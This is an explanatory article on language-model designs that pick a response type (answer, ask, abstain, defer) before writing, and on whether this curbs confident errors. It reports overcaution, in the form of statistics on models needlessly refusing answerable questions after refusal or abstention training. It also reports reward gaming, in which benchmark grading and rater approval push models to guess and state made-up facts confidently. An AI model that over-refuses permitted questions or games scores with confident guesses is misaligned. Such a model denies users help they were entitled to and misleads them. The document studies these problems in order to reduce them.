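# Language models that choose a type of response before writing it, and whether this prevents confident errors

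## Why a model might choose how to respond before it responds

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their false answers often sound as fluent and confident as their true ones, and several research groups have tried to reduce such errors by splitting each reply into two steps. The first step picks a response type: an answer, a question back to the user, an admission of ignorance, or a handover to something better able to help. The second step writes text of that type. Such a system is a two-stage design, and the part that picks the response type is the selector.

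Researchers disagree about where to put the selector that chooses the type of response. Some place it outside the model that writes the text. Others train the model to state its choice in a special token, or let it draft and reason before choosing. Still others prefer to have the model answer every question and attach a confidence score that a filter can act on afterwards. The case for having any selector starts from how ordinary text generation works.

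### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with each token's probability computed given all the tokens before it:

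P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) can therefore define a language model as just a probability distribution over token sequences.

The most important step here is feeding each chosen word back into the model. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about someone's birthday and gives "March" a probability of 0.12 and the other eleven months about 0.08 each. If "March" is drawn, the text doesn't show whether its probability was 0.12 or 0.99, and the model continues from it either way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts, and anyone who saw only one of those replies would have had no reason to doubt it.

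### Two reasons for uncertainty

A model's probabilities can spread out for different reasons. The question "Who won the deciding match?" doesn't specify the sport, competition or year, so even a model that remembered every result couldn't tell which one was meant. Uncertainty caused by missing details in the question is a question gap. The question "What did a kilogram of T55 flour cost at the Rungis wholesale market, near Paris, on 14 March 2019?" is complete and has a definite answer, but the model may well not know it. This is a knowledge gap. Technical papers often classify question gaps as "aleatoric" uncertainty and knowledge gaps as "epistemic" uncertainty.

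Knowledge gaps are hard to avoid because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Each one has to appear in the training data, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting with arbitrary facts like these, that the error rate after basic training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, at least about a fifth of the answers about birthdays should be wrong. Later training can lower that rate, for instance by teaching the model to abstain.

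Both gaps can spread probability over many tokens, which are team names in one case and prices in the other. Researchers disagree about whether the model's ordinary output is enough to tell the gaps apart, but the two call for different replies. The model can fix the question gap in one turn by asking the user, "Which match do you mean?" Asking about the flour gains nothing because the user has already given every detail, so the model should look up the price or admit that it doesn't have it.

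In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested how much clarifying ambiguous questions improves accuracy by itself. They used 1,832 real search questions, 58.5% of which had more than one reading. One asks for the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", who is Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour. Exact wording raised the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 59.1% to 68.7%, but that of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, only from 33.1% to 33.7%, apparently because the smaller model lacked the facts under any wording. A system that can only ask for clarification would leave most of that model's errors in place.

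### Response types and two kinds of collapse

Four response types cover most of the designs: answering, asking for clarification, abstaining (declining because the answer would probably be wrong), and deferring to a person, a tool or a stronger model. Usage varies between papers. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" for refusals in general, including refusals of harmful requests, and recommends it for ambiguous questions too. The narrower sense is more useful for studying errors because it separates abstaining from asking for clarification. A user can fix the problem by answering a question like "Which match?", but usually can't after being told "I don't know".

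Two failures are easy to confuse because both involve the word "collapse". Confident collapse occurs when a system states one wrong answer in a single reply with no sign of doubt, although it had, or should have had, grounds for doubt. In the DeepSeek birthday example, the answers varied between attempts, which was a ground for doubt, but the replies gave no sign of this. A harder case is a model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. The system should have had grounds for doubt, but a selector that looks for spread across possible answers would find none.

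Selector collapse occurs when training drives the selector to pick the same response type for nearly every prompt. A selector stuck on "answer" prevents no confident errors, while one stuck on "abstain" prevents them all but makes the system useless. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about errors, noting that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none. Too much abstention is also a problem in practice. Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which training on examples of abstention made models decline more questions that they should have answered. A drop in wrong answers therefore means little unless coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is also reported.

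### The reply as a product

Write x for the prompt, c for the response type and a for the text of the reply. A two-stage design produces type and text with probability

P(c, a | x) = P(c | x) × P(a | x, c)

The selector supplies P(c | x) and the writing stage supplies P(a | x, c).

Every language model already fits this formula, because P(c | x) is just the total probability of all replies of type c. An ordinary model therefore has a selector in a weak sense. Suppose that for the flour question, 30% of the probability is on versions of "I don't know" and 70% is on prices, with no single price more than 2% likely to be right. Random sampling then gives the user a price 70% of the time. That percentage reflects what replies to such questions looked like in training, and no step compares the value of a guess that is at most 2% likely to be right with the value of admitting ignorance.

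In a two-stage design, a component computes P(c | x), the probability of each response type given the prompt, before the model writes any text. Engineers can then inspect this step, train it separately or replace it with a rule. The design also prevents the opening words from determining the response type by accident. A reply that begins "The price was" will usually continue with a number, although a model can sometimes correct itself later.

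The same formula shows the weakness of choosing first. If the selector picks "answer" for the flour question, the writing stage will produce a price as confidently as an ordinary model would. Choosing first prevents an error only when the selector has a decent estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, which is the harder part, and a rule for using that estimate.

### When an answer is worth the risk

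Let a right answer score +1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. The expected score of answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p > λ/(1 + λ). The value λ/(1 + λ) is the answer threshold, and it equals 0.8 when λ = 4. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the system should abstain even though the answer is more likely right than wrong.

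| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | Expected score of answering when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

The rule is much older than language models. It is usually called Chow's rule, after Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. Chow's version assigns a penalty to declining, and *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows how to convert to it. Measured against a perfect score, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + λ. Dividing both by 1 + λ, with λ = 4, gives a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, which again gives a threshold of 0.8.

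A selector doesn't need the exact value of p to follow the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision when the threshold is 0.8. Mistakes close to the threshold also add little expected loss. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected loss from choosing wrongly as (1 + λ) times the distance between p and the threshold. At λ = 4, answering with p = 0.79 adds an expected loss of only 0.05 compared with abstaining, whereas answering with p = 0.2 adds 3.

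The selector needs an estimate of the model's chance of success that falls on the correct side of the threshold, and the scoring rule can't supply one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that its own scoring rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model has access to its true chance of success.

In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to questions about a hospital database. They trained small classifiers to estimate p from the record of the model's database queries and their results, and withheld any answer whose estimate fell below the threshold. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was wrong on 46% of the answers it delivered. With λ = 9, it averaged −3.02 points per question, while the system with the rule declined nearly everything and averaged +0.03,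 the same as refusing every question. That score is slightly positive because the benchmark gives a point for declining the few questions that the database can't answer. A selector that always abstains hasn't necessarily collapsed, because refusing everything can be the best policy when the underlying model is poor and wrong answers are heavily penalized.

The same arithmetic extends to the other response types and shows why the two gaps need different treatment. Keep λ = 4, and suppose that three matches are equally likely readings of "the deciding match" and that the model can correctly name the winner of each. Picking one at random is worth 1/3 − 2/3 × 4, or about −2.3. Suppose that asking carries a penalty of 0.1 for the user's trouble and leads to an answer with a 0.95 chance of being right. Asking is then worth 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, which is better than the zero for abstaining. For the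 flour price, asking carries the same penalty but doesn't change p, so it is worse than abstaining. Deferring to a price database with the same 0.95 reliability, at a penalty of 0.2, would be worth 0.55. The numbers are invented, but the ranking holds over a wide range of them. The simple threshold is limited because it compares only answering and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out question gaps, such as when a user asks about phones but means land lines.

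### Spoken dialogue systems

Engineers were choosing replies this way around 2000 for systems that could mishear people. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes a prototype automated receptionist for Microsoft's campus. The system separately estimated the probabilities that the visitor wasn't addressing it, that it hadn't received the words correctly, and that the visitor's intention was unclear. It then chose the action with the highest expected utility before working out the wording. When a visitor asked for Fred Smith, the speech recognizer garbled the end of the sentence, but the intention was clear enough that the receptionist offered to call him. The recognizer also garbled a longer request about a friend on the third floor. The most likely interpretation had a probability of only about one half, so the system apologized and asked the visitor to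 repeat the request.

*DeepListener* (Horvitz and Paek, 2000) applied the same idea to spoken commands, weighing the consequences of mishearing a word. In one session, the system offered a scheduling service and picked up a muffled "yes". Consent was the most probable reading, but the system still asked the user to repeat the answer because asking again had a higher expected utility than acting on the "yes".

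These systems had an easier job. They chose from a short list of actions, and much of their uncertainty was about what the user had said or meant, where asking another question nearly always helps. The researchers set many of the probabilities and utilities by hand. A language model can write anything about any subject, so its selector has to estimate the chance of being right across a huge range of questions, including ones the user can't help with. By default, current models make little use of the options those early systems had. Baan and colleagues found that the six models they tested rarely asked for clarification or abstained.

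### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of this habit to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". In the terms used above, λ and the threshold are both zero. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention, just as a student should never leave a multiple-choice question blank when wrong answers lose no marks.

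Kalai and colleagues base their argument on two imaginary models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly. Model B is the same except that it guesses wherever Model A would abstain. Suppose both can answer 60 of 100 questions, and Model B guesses 4 of the other 40 correctly. If only correct answers count, Model B scores 64 and Model A scores 60, even though Model B gives 36 false answers and Model A gives none. If each false answer also loses 4 points (λ = 4), Model A still scores 60, but Model B scores −80. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

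Their remedy is to tell the model in the question to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty comes from solving the threshold formula for λ. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. The 2025 preprint gives 2, a misprint that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.

An experiment in the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the argument some empirical support. Four leading models of late 2025 each answered factual questions twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers but lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who follows the usual leaderboards would discard it. When the prompt stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers,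 the same check raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Guessing provably raises a model's expected score when answers are graded only as right or wrong. The experiment doesn't directly test whether this grading is why models keep guessing, since nobody retrained a model under different rules. It's still plausible, because developers select models and training methods by these scores.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough, though. Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty, which went as high as 100 points. At that level, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.99. The models still answered almost every question, even on very hard exams, and also instructing them to base the decision on their confidence changed little. Kalai and colleagues, using different questions and wording, found that models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But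 at penalties of 3 and 9, all four of their models still scored worse without the check than if they had abstained every time.

Wang and colleagues then had each model report its confidence and made the decision themselves by applying the threshold to that number. On the hard exam, at penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and the other nine models also improved. Refusing every question would have scored zero, so on material this hard the rule helped mainly by getting the models to stop answering.

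## The view that the decision belongs outside the text generator

Some researchers would build whole systems that make the decision outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did when they applied the threshold. A language model could still help estimate what the system knows, and would still write the text, but separate code would choose the response type.

One argument for this view is that models choose badly when left to choose for themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave server-maintenance instructions to five widely used setups of coding agents (language models that run commands on a computer). When agents acted on the wrong target, the main cause was that the instruction left the target unclear, even though the agents could have asked. A choice that a model makes in the middle of a long passage of reasoning is also hard to check. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points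 out that a reviewer first has to work out what the alternatives were and what standard the model applied.

### Actions, context and a rule

Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, gives the fullest statement of this view. Sun, a researcher at IBM, describes each decision with three parts. There is a finite set of actions, such as answering or asking. There is a context c, which holds everything relevant to the choice, including the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, and numerical signals such as an estimate of whether the system knows enough to act. Finally, a fixed rule δ turns the context into an action, and the same context always gives the same action. One common form of the rule picks the allowed action a with the highest value of

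R(a, c) − Σₖ λₖ Cₖ(a, c)

where R is the benefit of the action, each Cₖ is a cost, such as time or money, and λₖ is the weight on that cost. If the only actions are answering and abstaining, and answering has a benefit of p and a single cost of 1 − p, this reduces to the answer threshold.

A language model can still supply the signals, as long as the system records them as explicit values. When something goes wrong, an engineer can check whether the signal was wrong, whether the rule handled a correct signal badly, or whether the model failed to carry out the chosen action. An ordinary model produces the signal, chooses the action and carries it out in a single call, so the engineer can't inspect or repair one step separately. Explicit rules also make it easy to impose hard limits ("never retry a failed booking without asking a question first") or to raise the penalty for errors by editing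 one number.

### Scheduling a meeting

In Sun's simplest experiment, a system has to book a meeting, which requires a date, a start time, a duration and the attendees. Sun wrote eight versions of one request, with zero to four of these fields missing. Some also referred to a field vaguely, as in "Jack's usual slot". A second model played the user and could supply any detail when asked. The system had six turns, and Sun ran each version ten times.

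In the separated design, one call to the model marked each field as given or not given, and code divided the number of given fields by four. The system booked the meeting if the result was 1 and otherwise asked for the missing fields. After a failed booking, it always asked before trying again. In the prompt-only baseline, the same model decided in one call whether to ask or book. The table shows how often each system booked the right meeting with Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model, and with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024.

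| Missing fields | Granite, prompt only | Granite, separate rule | Llama, prompt only | Llama, separate rule | Llama, separate rule and corrected question writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The Llama result with one missing field shows the benefit of tracing a failure. When only the duration was missing, the signal was correct at 0.75 and the rule correctly called for a question. But the question generated was about the date and time, which the user had already given, and half of those runs failed. After Sun changed only the instructions for writing questions, all the runs succeeded. A different fault remained in the request for a meeting with "the usual team". The signal treated this phrase as naming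 the attendees, and the rule could not detect this error.

The test has only eight requests, all describing the same meeting with Jack, and the 10% for Granite is one success in ten runs. Sun's signal also had an advantage because its instructions give "Jack's usual slot" as an example of a missing date, and one of the test requests uses exactly those words. The baseline was only told to ask about anything missing or unclear, so better instructions may explain some of the gap. The Llama repair is more convincing evidence for the design because only one component changed.

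### Searching with two signals

Another of Sun's tests uses an artificial directory of 200 people, each with five attributes, such as department and location. The system gets a partial description of one person and can ask for another attribute, open a candidate's profile, or reject that candidate and try the next. Its sufficiency signal is 1 divided by the number of matching candidates. After it opens a profile, a correctness signal measures how common that person's previously unknown attributes are among the other candidates. If one of the four other candidates shares the person's job level, the signal is 0.25, which is below the cutoff of 0.5.

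The right action can depend on both the correctness signal and the number of remaining candidates. When the correctness signal is low, the system should try the next candidate if few remain, but asking for another attribute is better if many do.

In the hardest scenario, one question cut the candidates from twelve to five. The system then opened the wrong profile, which ruled out that person and another at the same job level, leaving three. The system with the separate rule found the right person in all 20 runs. The prompt-only model did so 35% of the time, and adding the rule to its prompt didn't help.

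That comparison provides little evidence about where the choice should be made. Ordinary code computed both of Sun's signals and kept the list of candidates up to date, while the model's prompt didn't indicate that the list had shrunk. In a scenario where the prompt included the relevant counts, the model with the written rule scored 100%, the same as the separate code. Sun also had to add ten specially designed people to the directory to create the hardest scenario.

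A third experiment, on document search, gives better evidence. The system had to decide whether the passages it had found were enough to answer a question or whether to fetch more. A run counted as a success if the final passages contained the answer, whether or not the system then stated it correctly. On 50 real search questions that needed further searching, the prompt-only model succeeded 12% of the time. When the same model judged the passages and a fixed rule acted on its judgment, success rose to 86%. (Sun's tables give 14% and 88%.) In 28 of its 44 failures, the prompt-only model wrote that the passages didn't contain the answer and then chose to stop anyway. In those cases its assessment was right, and only the step from assessment to action failed, which is the step the fixed rule takes over.

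The most accurate version combined the model's judgment with a measure of how closely the passages resembled the question, and it failed on three of the 50. In all three cases, both signals wrongly indicated that the passages were good enough, so the rule, working as designed, stopped too early. These errors can be traced in the log, but the design didn't prevent them.

### Tests with newer models

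Granite 4 Micro and Llama 3 are weak by current standards, but better models still seem to need outside help, at least in coding. *CONTRA* (2026) tests an explicit procedure that lists possible questions about a programming task and filters out the unnecessary ones. The procedure picked the right questions more reliably than two methods that left the decision to the model, and this held for agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

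Other designs separate the choice from the writing at different points. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) attaches small classifiers to a web-browsing agent. The classifiers choose the action when their confidence is high, and the language model writes only the text that the agent has to type. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has a single model write two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seems. Code then asks for clarification whenever the second number reaches a fixed threshold. Only this rule is outside the model, which still produces the numbers. Across five models, including GPT-5.1, separating the two kinds of uncertainty raised the average score for asking at the right times by 73% on simulated household tasks, compared with using a single confidence number.

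*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) separates the decision from the text generator most completely. Its selector is Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice from a fixed list and a confidence score instead of text. If the score is high enough, the system carries out the choice. Otherwise, a strong language model takes over. The system succeeded on 95 of 100 simulated tasks, compared with 88 for the strong model (Qwen3.8-Max) alone.

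An outside benchmark was less favorable. Jev picked the right software function 98.4% of the time, but was right only 52% of the time about whether to call any function, about the same as a coin toss. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so a threshold of 0.7 would still let wrong calls through. In a separate test of 60 multi-turn tasks, a cheap language model that decided for itself when to call a stronger one succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 85% for the system with Jev, although a difference that small could be chance. Choosing between tools is easy to hand to a separate selector, but avoiding confident errors depends more on deciding correctly whether to act at all, which Jev did much less reliably.

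### Whether the output layer can tell the gaps apart

There's also a more theoretical argument for placing the selector elsewhere, which is that a model's final probabilities can't distinguish a knowledge gap from a question gap. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, make a closely related argument about questions with several right answers. Extended to the two gaps, it runs as follows:

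1. At each step, the model gives every token a raw score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, using pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
2. Softmax preserves only the differences between logits. Scores of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 30 and 28.
3. The overall level of the logits reflects how much relevant material the model saw in training. A model might have met a question three times, with a different answer each time, or 3,000 times, with the same three answers equally often. The logits would be higher in the second case, but both cases give each answer a probability of one third.
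4. Evenly spread probabilities can therefore mean that the model knows very little or that several answers are acceptable. A selector that sees only the probabilities can't tell whether to abstain or ask.

The second premise is mathematically true, but the third is less certain. The standard training objective depends only on the probabilities, so raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change it, and the objective itself gives no reason for the logits' overall level to reflect evidence. Ma and colleagues argue that training constrains the level anyway. They take the K largest logits and estimate the lack of knowledge as K / Σ(z + 1), which gives 2/40 = 0.05 for logits of 20 and 18, and 2/60 ≈ 0.033 for logits of 30 and 28. If they're right about the level, the information missing from the probabilities is still available in the logits.

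The fourth premise treats a question gap like a question with several right answers. Ma and colleagues' example, a request to name any US president, has several right answers but is not ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested the two situations separately. Having several valid answers raised standard uncertainty scores, but for ambiguous questions the scores stayed lower than for wrong answers, because models settled on one interpretation and answered it with apparent confidence. A question gap may therefore not spread the probabilities at all. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that uncertainty estimates that work well on unambiguous questions become nearly random on ambiguous ones. This makes the spread of probabilities an even worse guide than the argument claims, but for a different reason.

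The argument also doesn't show that a model can't respond differently to the two gaps. The model assigns probabilities to the openings of questions and refusals as well as answers, so training could make "Which match?" likely for one prompt and "I don't know" likely for another. Softmax doesn't prevent this. The argument only rules out a selector that relies solely on how evenly the probabilities are spread over possible answers.

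Even the output probabilities can reveal the difference if the system runs the model more than once. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose measuring how much extra context C reduces the spread of the answers Y to a prompt x:

gain = H(Y | x) − average of H(Y | x, C)

H is entropy, a standard measure of spread. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to three possible winners of "the deciding match", giving an entropy of 1.58 bits. If specifying the match leaves only one possible winner, asking which match the user means gains the full 1.58 bits. Three equally likely flour prices have the same entropy, but if the question is already complete, clarifying it gains nothing, while looking up the price gains 1.58 bits. The calculation directly identifies the useful action, but the designer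 has to anticipate each possible source of uncertainty and find or simulate context to test it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call uncertainty "epistemic" if the system can reduce it, so information missing from a question creates epistemic uncertainty for a system that can ask for it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also finds that the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on how one observes the model. For a selector, identifying which action would help matters more than applying the correct label.

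An earlier experiment shows the same idea on a small scale. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) trained a small model on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and some with answers that changed at random each time. When the prompt supplied an answer, the model updated its prediction only for questions with fixed answers. However, each question carried a marker of its type, so the model didn't have to infer the type.

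The main reply to the output-layer argument is that the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits, may still encode the difference. Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Latent Control*, trained small networks to read the hidden states of unmodified models and choose between answering, asking, using a tool and abstaining. On a benchmark for this choice, accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 52.7% to 65.1%, and most of the other models also improved. This suggests that the hidden states contained information that the models weren't using. But the networks read those states while the model was writing a reply, so the result doesn't show that the information exists before writing starts. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026)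 also both suggest that hidden states add only a little when predicting whether an answer is correct.

The output-layer argument is therefore a good reason to give a selector more than one set of probabilities, but it doesn't show that the selector has to be outside the model.

### Whether a fixed rule escapes gaming

A developer could train the selector instead of writing a rule, but a trained selector tends to learn whatever earns the best ratings. Suppose human raters approve every right answer, catch only one wrong answer in five, and approve "I don't know" half the time. A flour price with a 2% chance of being right then has a 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.804 probability of approval, compared with 0.5 for abstaining, so a selector trained on those ratings will learn to answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people or systems optimize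 for it.

An untested sketch from 2026 proposes using fixed thresholds to choose between answering, asking, abstaining and deferring. Its author isn't a specialist, and an automatic filter rejected it from the online forum where it was posted. The thresholds apply to numerical scores for five kinds of uncertainty: randomness in the task, missing knowledge, missing context, disagreement about values, and unfamiliar input. The author argues that the selector can't learn to game the thresholds because they aren't trained on human ratings.

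That's true of the thresholds, but the rule also depends on how the five numbers are produced. In the flour example, a confidence signal trained to predict the raters' approval would learn to output 0.804, which clears a fixed threshold of 0.8. The system would follow the rule and still give the user a made-up price. To avoid this, the sketch takes its signal for missing knowledge from internal features that the model's training doesn't affect. It leaves open whether real models have suitable features, and it's unclear why features that training never shaped would track what the model learned from training.

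The tested designs depend on learned signals too. Matsnev's numbers come from the language model itself, and Jev is a trained model. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a separate signal for ambiguity helps predict errors across models, but the signal it tested has to be learned from examples people labeled as ambiguous or clear. Even Sun's "fixed" threshold for document search came from trying settings on 30 practice questions.

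The signal's training data matters more than whether the rule is fixed. A signal trained on checked answers, and accurate for questions like the flour price, would give a confidence of about 0.02, and the same threshold would block the answer. Such a signal is harder to train for questions whose answers are hard to check. Fixed rules still make the problem easier to find, since an engineer can compare a recorded confidence of 0.804 with how often answers with that score are right.

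Some signals, such as whether a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, need no ratings, so raters' mistakes can't distort them directly. But *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current uncertainty measures capture how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they're correct. A fixed rule that relies on these measures therefore still lets through wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

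## The view that the model should state its choice in a special token

A developer can also leave the choice to the language model but make it visible. The developer adds tokens that stand for response types to the model's vocabulary, and trains the model to produce one of them before anything else. The same network therefore selects the response type and writes the text.

An ordinary model has too many possible replies for software to calculate P(c | x), the probability of response type c given prompt x, by adding up the probabilities of all replies of that type. If each reply starts with a type token, P(c | x) is the probability of that token, and a single run of the model gives it. Software can compare this probability with a threshold, insert the token the rule requires, and let the model continue.

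### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put a "refuse" token before every training reply that declined a request and a "respond" token before every other reply. The model learned to predict the right token and to write text that fits it. In use, the software emits the refuse token if its probability is above a set threshold, so lowering the threshold makes the model decline more often. Without the token, a developer who wanted a different refusal rate would have to retrain the model on data with a different share of refusals.

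Their example is the question of when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", which is a novel by H. G. Wells. With a low T, the reply starts with the refuse token and corrects the mistake. With a high T, it starts with the respond token and states that Orwell wrote the book in 1952.

A developer has to find a good T by trial, because the refuse token's probability is not the chance of a wrong answer. If it were, T would be 1 minus the answer threshold, so a threshold of 0.8 would mean T = 0.2. But Jain and colleagues trained the token on kinds of questions, not on the model's own errors. Its probability was also an imperfect guide to whether the model would refuse, with an average gap of 0.27 between predicted and actual refusal rates (0.23 after a simple rescaling).

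The main test used CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline and borderline requests that look similar but that it should answer. Jain and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals. For some versions, they added about 1,000 borderline examples. They tested the model on 1,000 requests to decline and 379 to answer.

| Training data | Tokens | F1 score | Answerable questions declined |
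|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | none | 0.644 | 1.3% |
| With refusals | none | 0.900 | 31.8% |
| With refusals | refuse/respond | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| With refusals and borderline examples | none | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| With refusals and borderline examples | refuse/respond | 0.940 | 13.3% |

F1 combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable requests that the model refused. A high F1 is easy to get here because most of the test requests should be refused, and a model that refused everything would score 0.84. The rate of needless refusals, in the last column, is more informative. Borderline examples cut it by almost 14 percentage points. The token cut it by another 5, but didn't help without those examples. With Mistral, another open model, the token increased needless refusals from 12.1% to 14.5%.

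A second experiment shows why the borderline examples matter. Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline about 2,000 questions on events it couldn't know about, such as last month's unemployment rate. The model also began declining about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. When they added an equal number of answerable questions about dated events, this side effect disappeared.

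Neither experiment measured whether the answers were correct. The model that judged the replies was told to ignore accuracy and decide only whether each reply was an answer or a refusal. For the borderline questions about dated events, Jain and colleagues had a larger model write the training answers and, to avoid summarizing copyrighted articles, allowed it to make up information without saying so. Those examples could teach the model to follow the respond token with made-up information. The token gives good control over how often a model declines, but these results don't show that the answers it does give are more reliable.

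### More than two choices

Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each category in CoCoNot. Incomplete requests leave out something necessary or rest on a false premise, and indeterminate ones have no settled answer. Unsupported requests need something the model lacks, such as live information. "Humanizing" requests treat the model as a person, for instance by asking its personal opinion on climate change. The fifth category is unsafe requests.

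Separate tokens could trigger a different response to each kind of request, such as a question to the user or a search, but Jain and colleagues used them only to adjust refusals. Setting the threshold T to 0.1 for the humanizing and indeterminate tokens raised correct refusals from 85.2% to 90.1% in the first category and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the second. Needless refusals of answerable questions rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%, whereas the same threshold with a single refuse token raised them from 13.3% to 22.8%. The researchers chose the two thresholds using the test questions, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

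Later designs have the model choose between other kinds of reply. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the model can ask for clarification, give one answer, or give several answers that cover different readings of the question. If a user asks "Who won the deciding match?", the model could list several matches and their winners, which saves the user a turn when there are only a few readings. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses a token to mark clarifying questions, but the model can reason before producing the token.

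Other tokens are for deferring. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), a model that works with images must begin its first response by stating whether it may use a zoom tool. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce tokens that express confidence in an answer, so that the system can send questions with low-confidence answers to another expert. The four options in *ARM* (2025) and *More* (2026) are ways of working out an answer (directly, with short or long reasoning, or with code). None of these sets of tokens covers all four of answering, asking, abstaining and deferring.

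### When the text doesn't match the token

Jain and colleagues warn that a type token makes a reply of the matching type likely but doesn't guarantee it. In their CoCoNot test, the judge classed 2.8% of the replies that began with the refuse token as answers (29 of 1,048) and 14.2% of those that began with the respond token as refusals (46 of 323). The token did make the model more consistent. When each question was tried five times, all the replies were of the same type for 87% of questions, compared with 81% for a model trained without the token.

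Many of the 29 were replies to humanizing requests. When asked for its opinion on climate change, the model said it had no personal opinions and then described the scientific consensus, which is a reasonable reply. A mismatch is more dangerous when the model signals doubt about a fact and then states it anyway. Software can prevent this by replacing the text after every refuse token with a fixed message, but this would also remove useful text, such as the correction about Orwell. The opposite mismatch can help, because a model that starts with the respond token and then declines may have avoided an error.

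*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that ordinary words can work similarly to a special token. In a small Qwen model, the internal signal that predicted refusals mainly raised the probability of the word "as", because nearly every refusal began "As of my knowledge cutoff". The paper interprets the signal as a commitment to that opening, not as general knowledge of what the model knows, and notes that even this opening doesn't guarantee a refusal.

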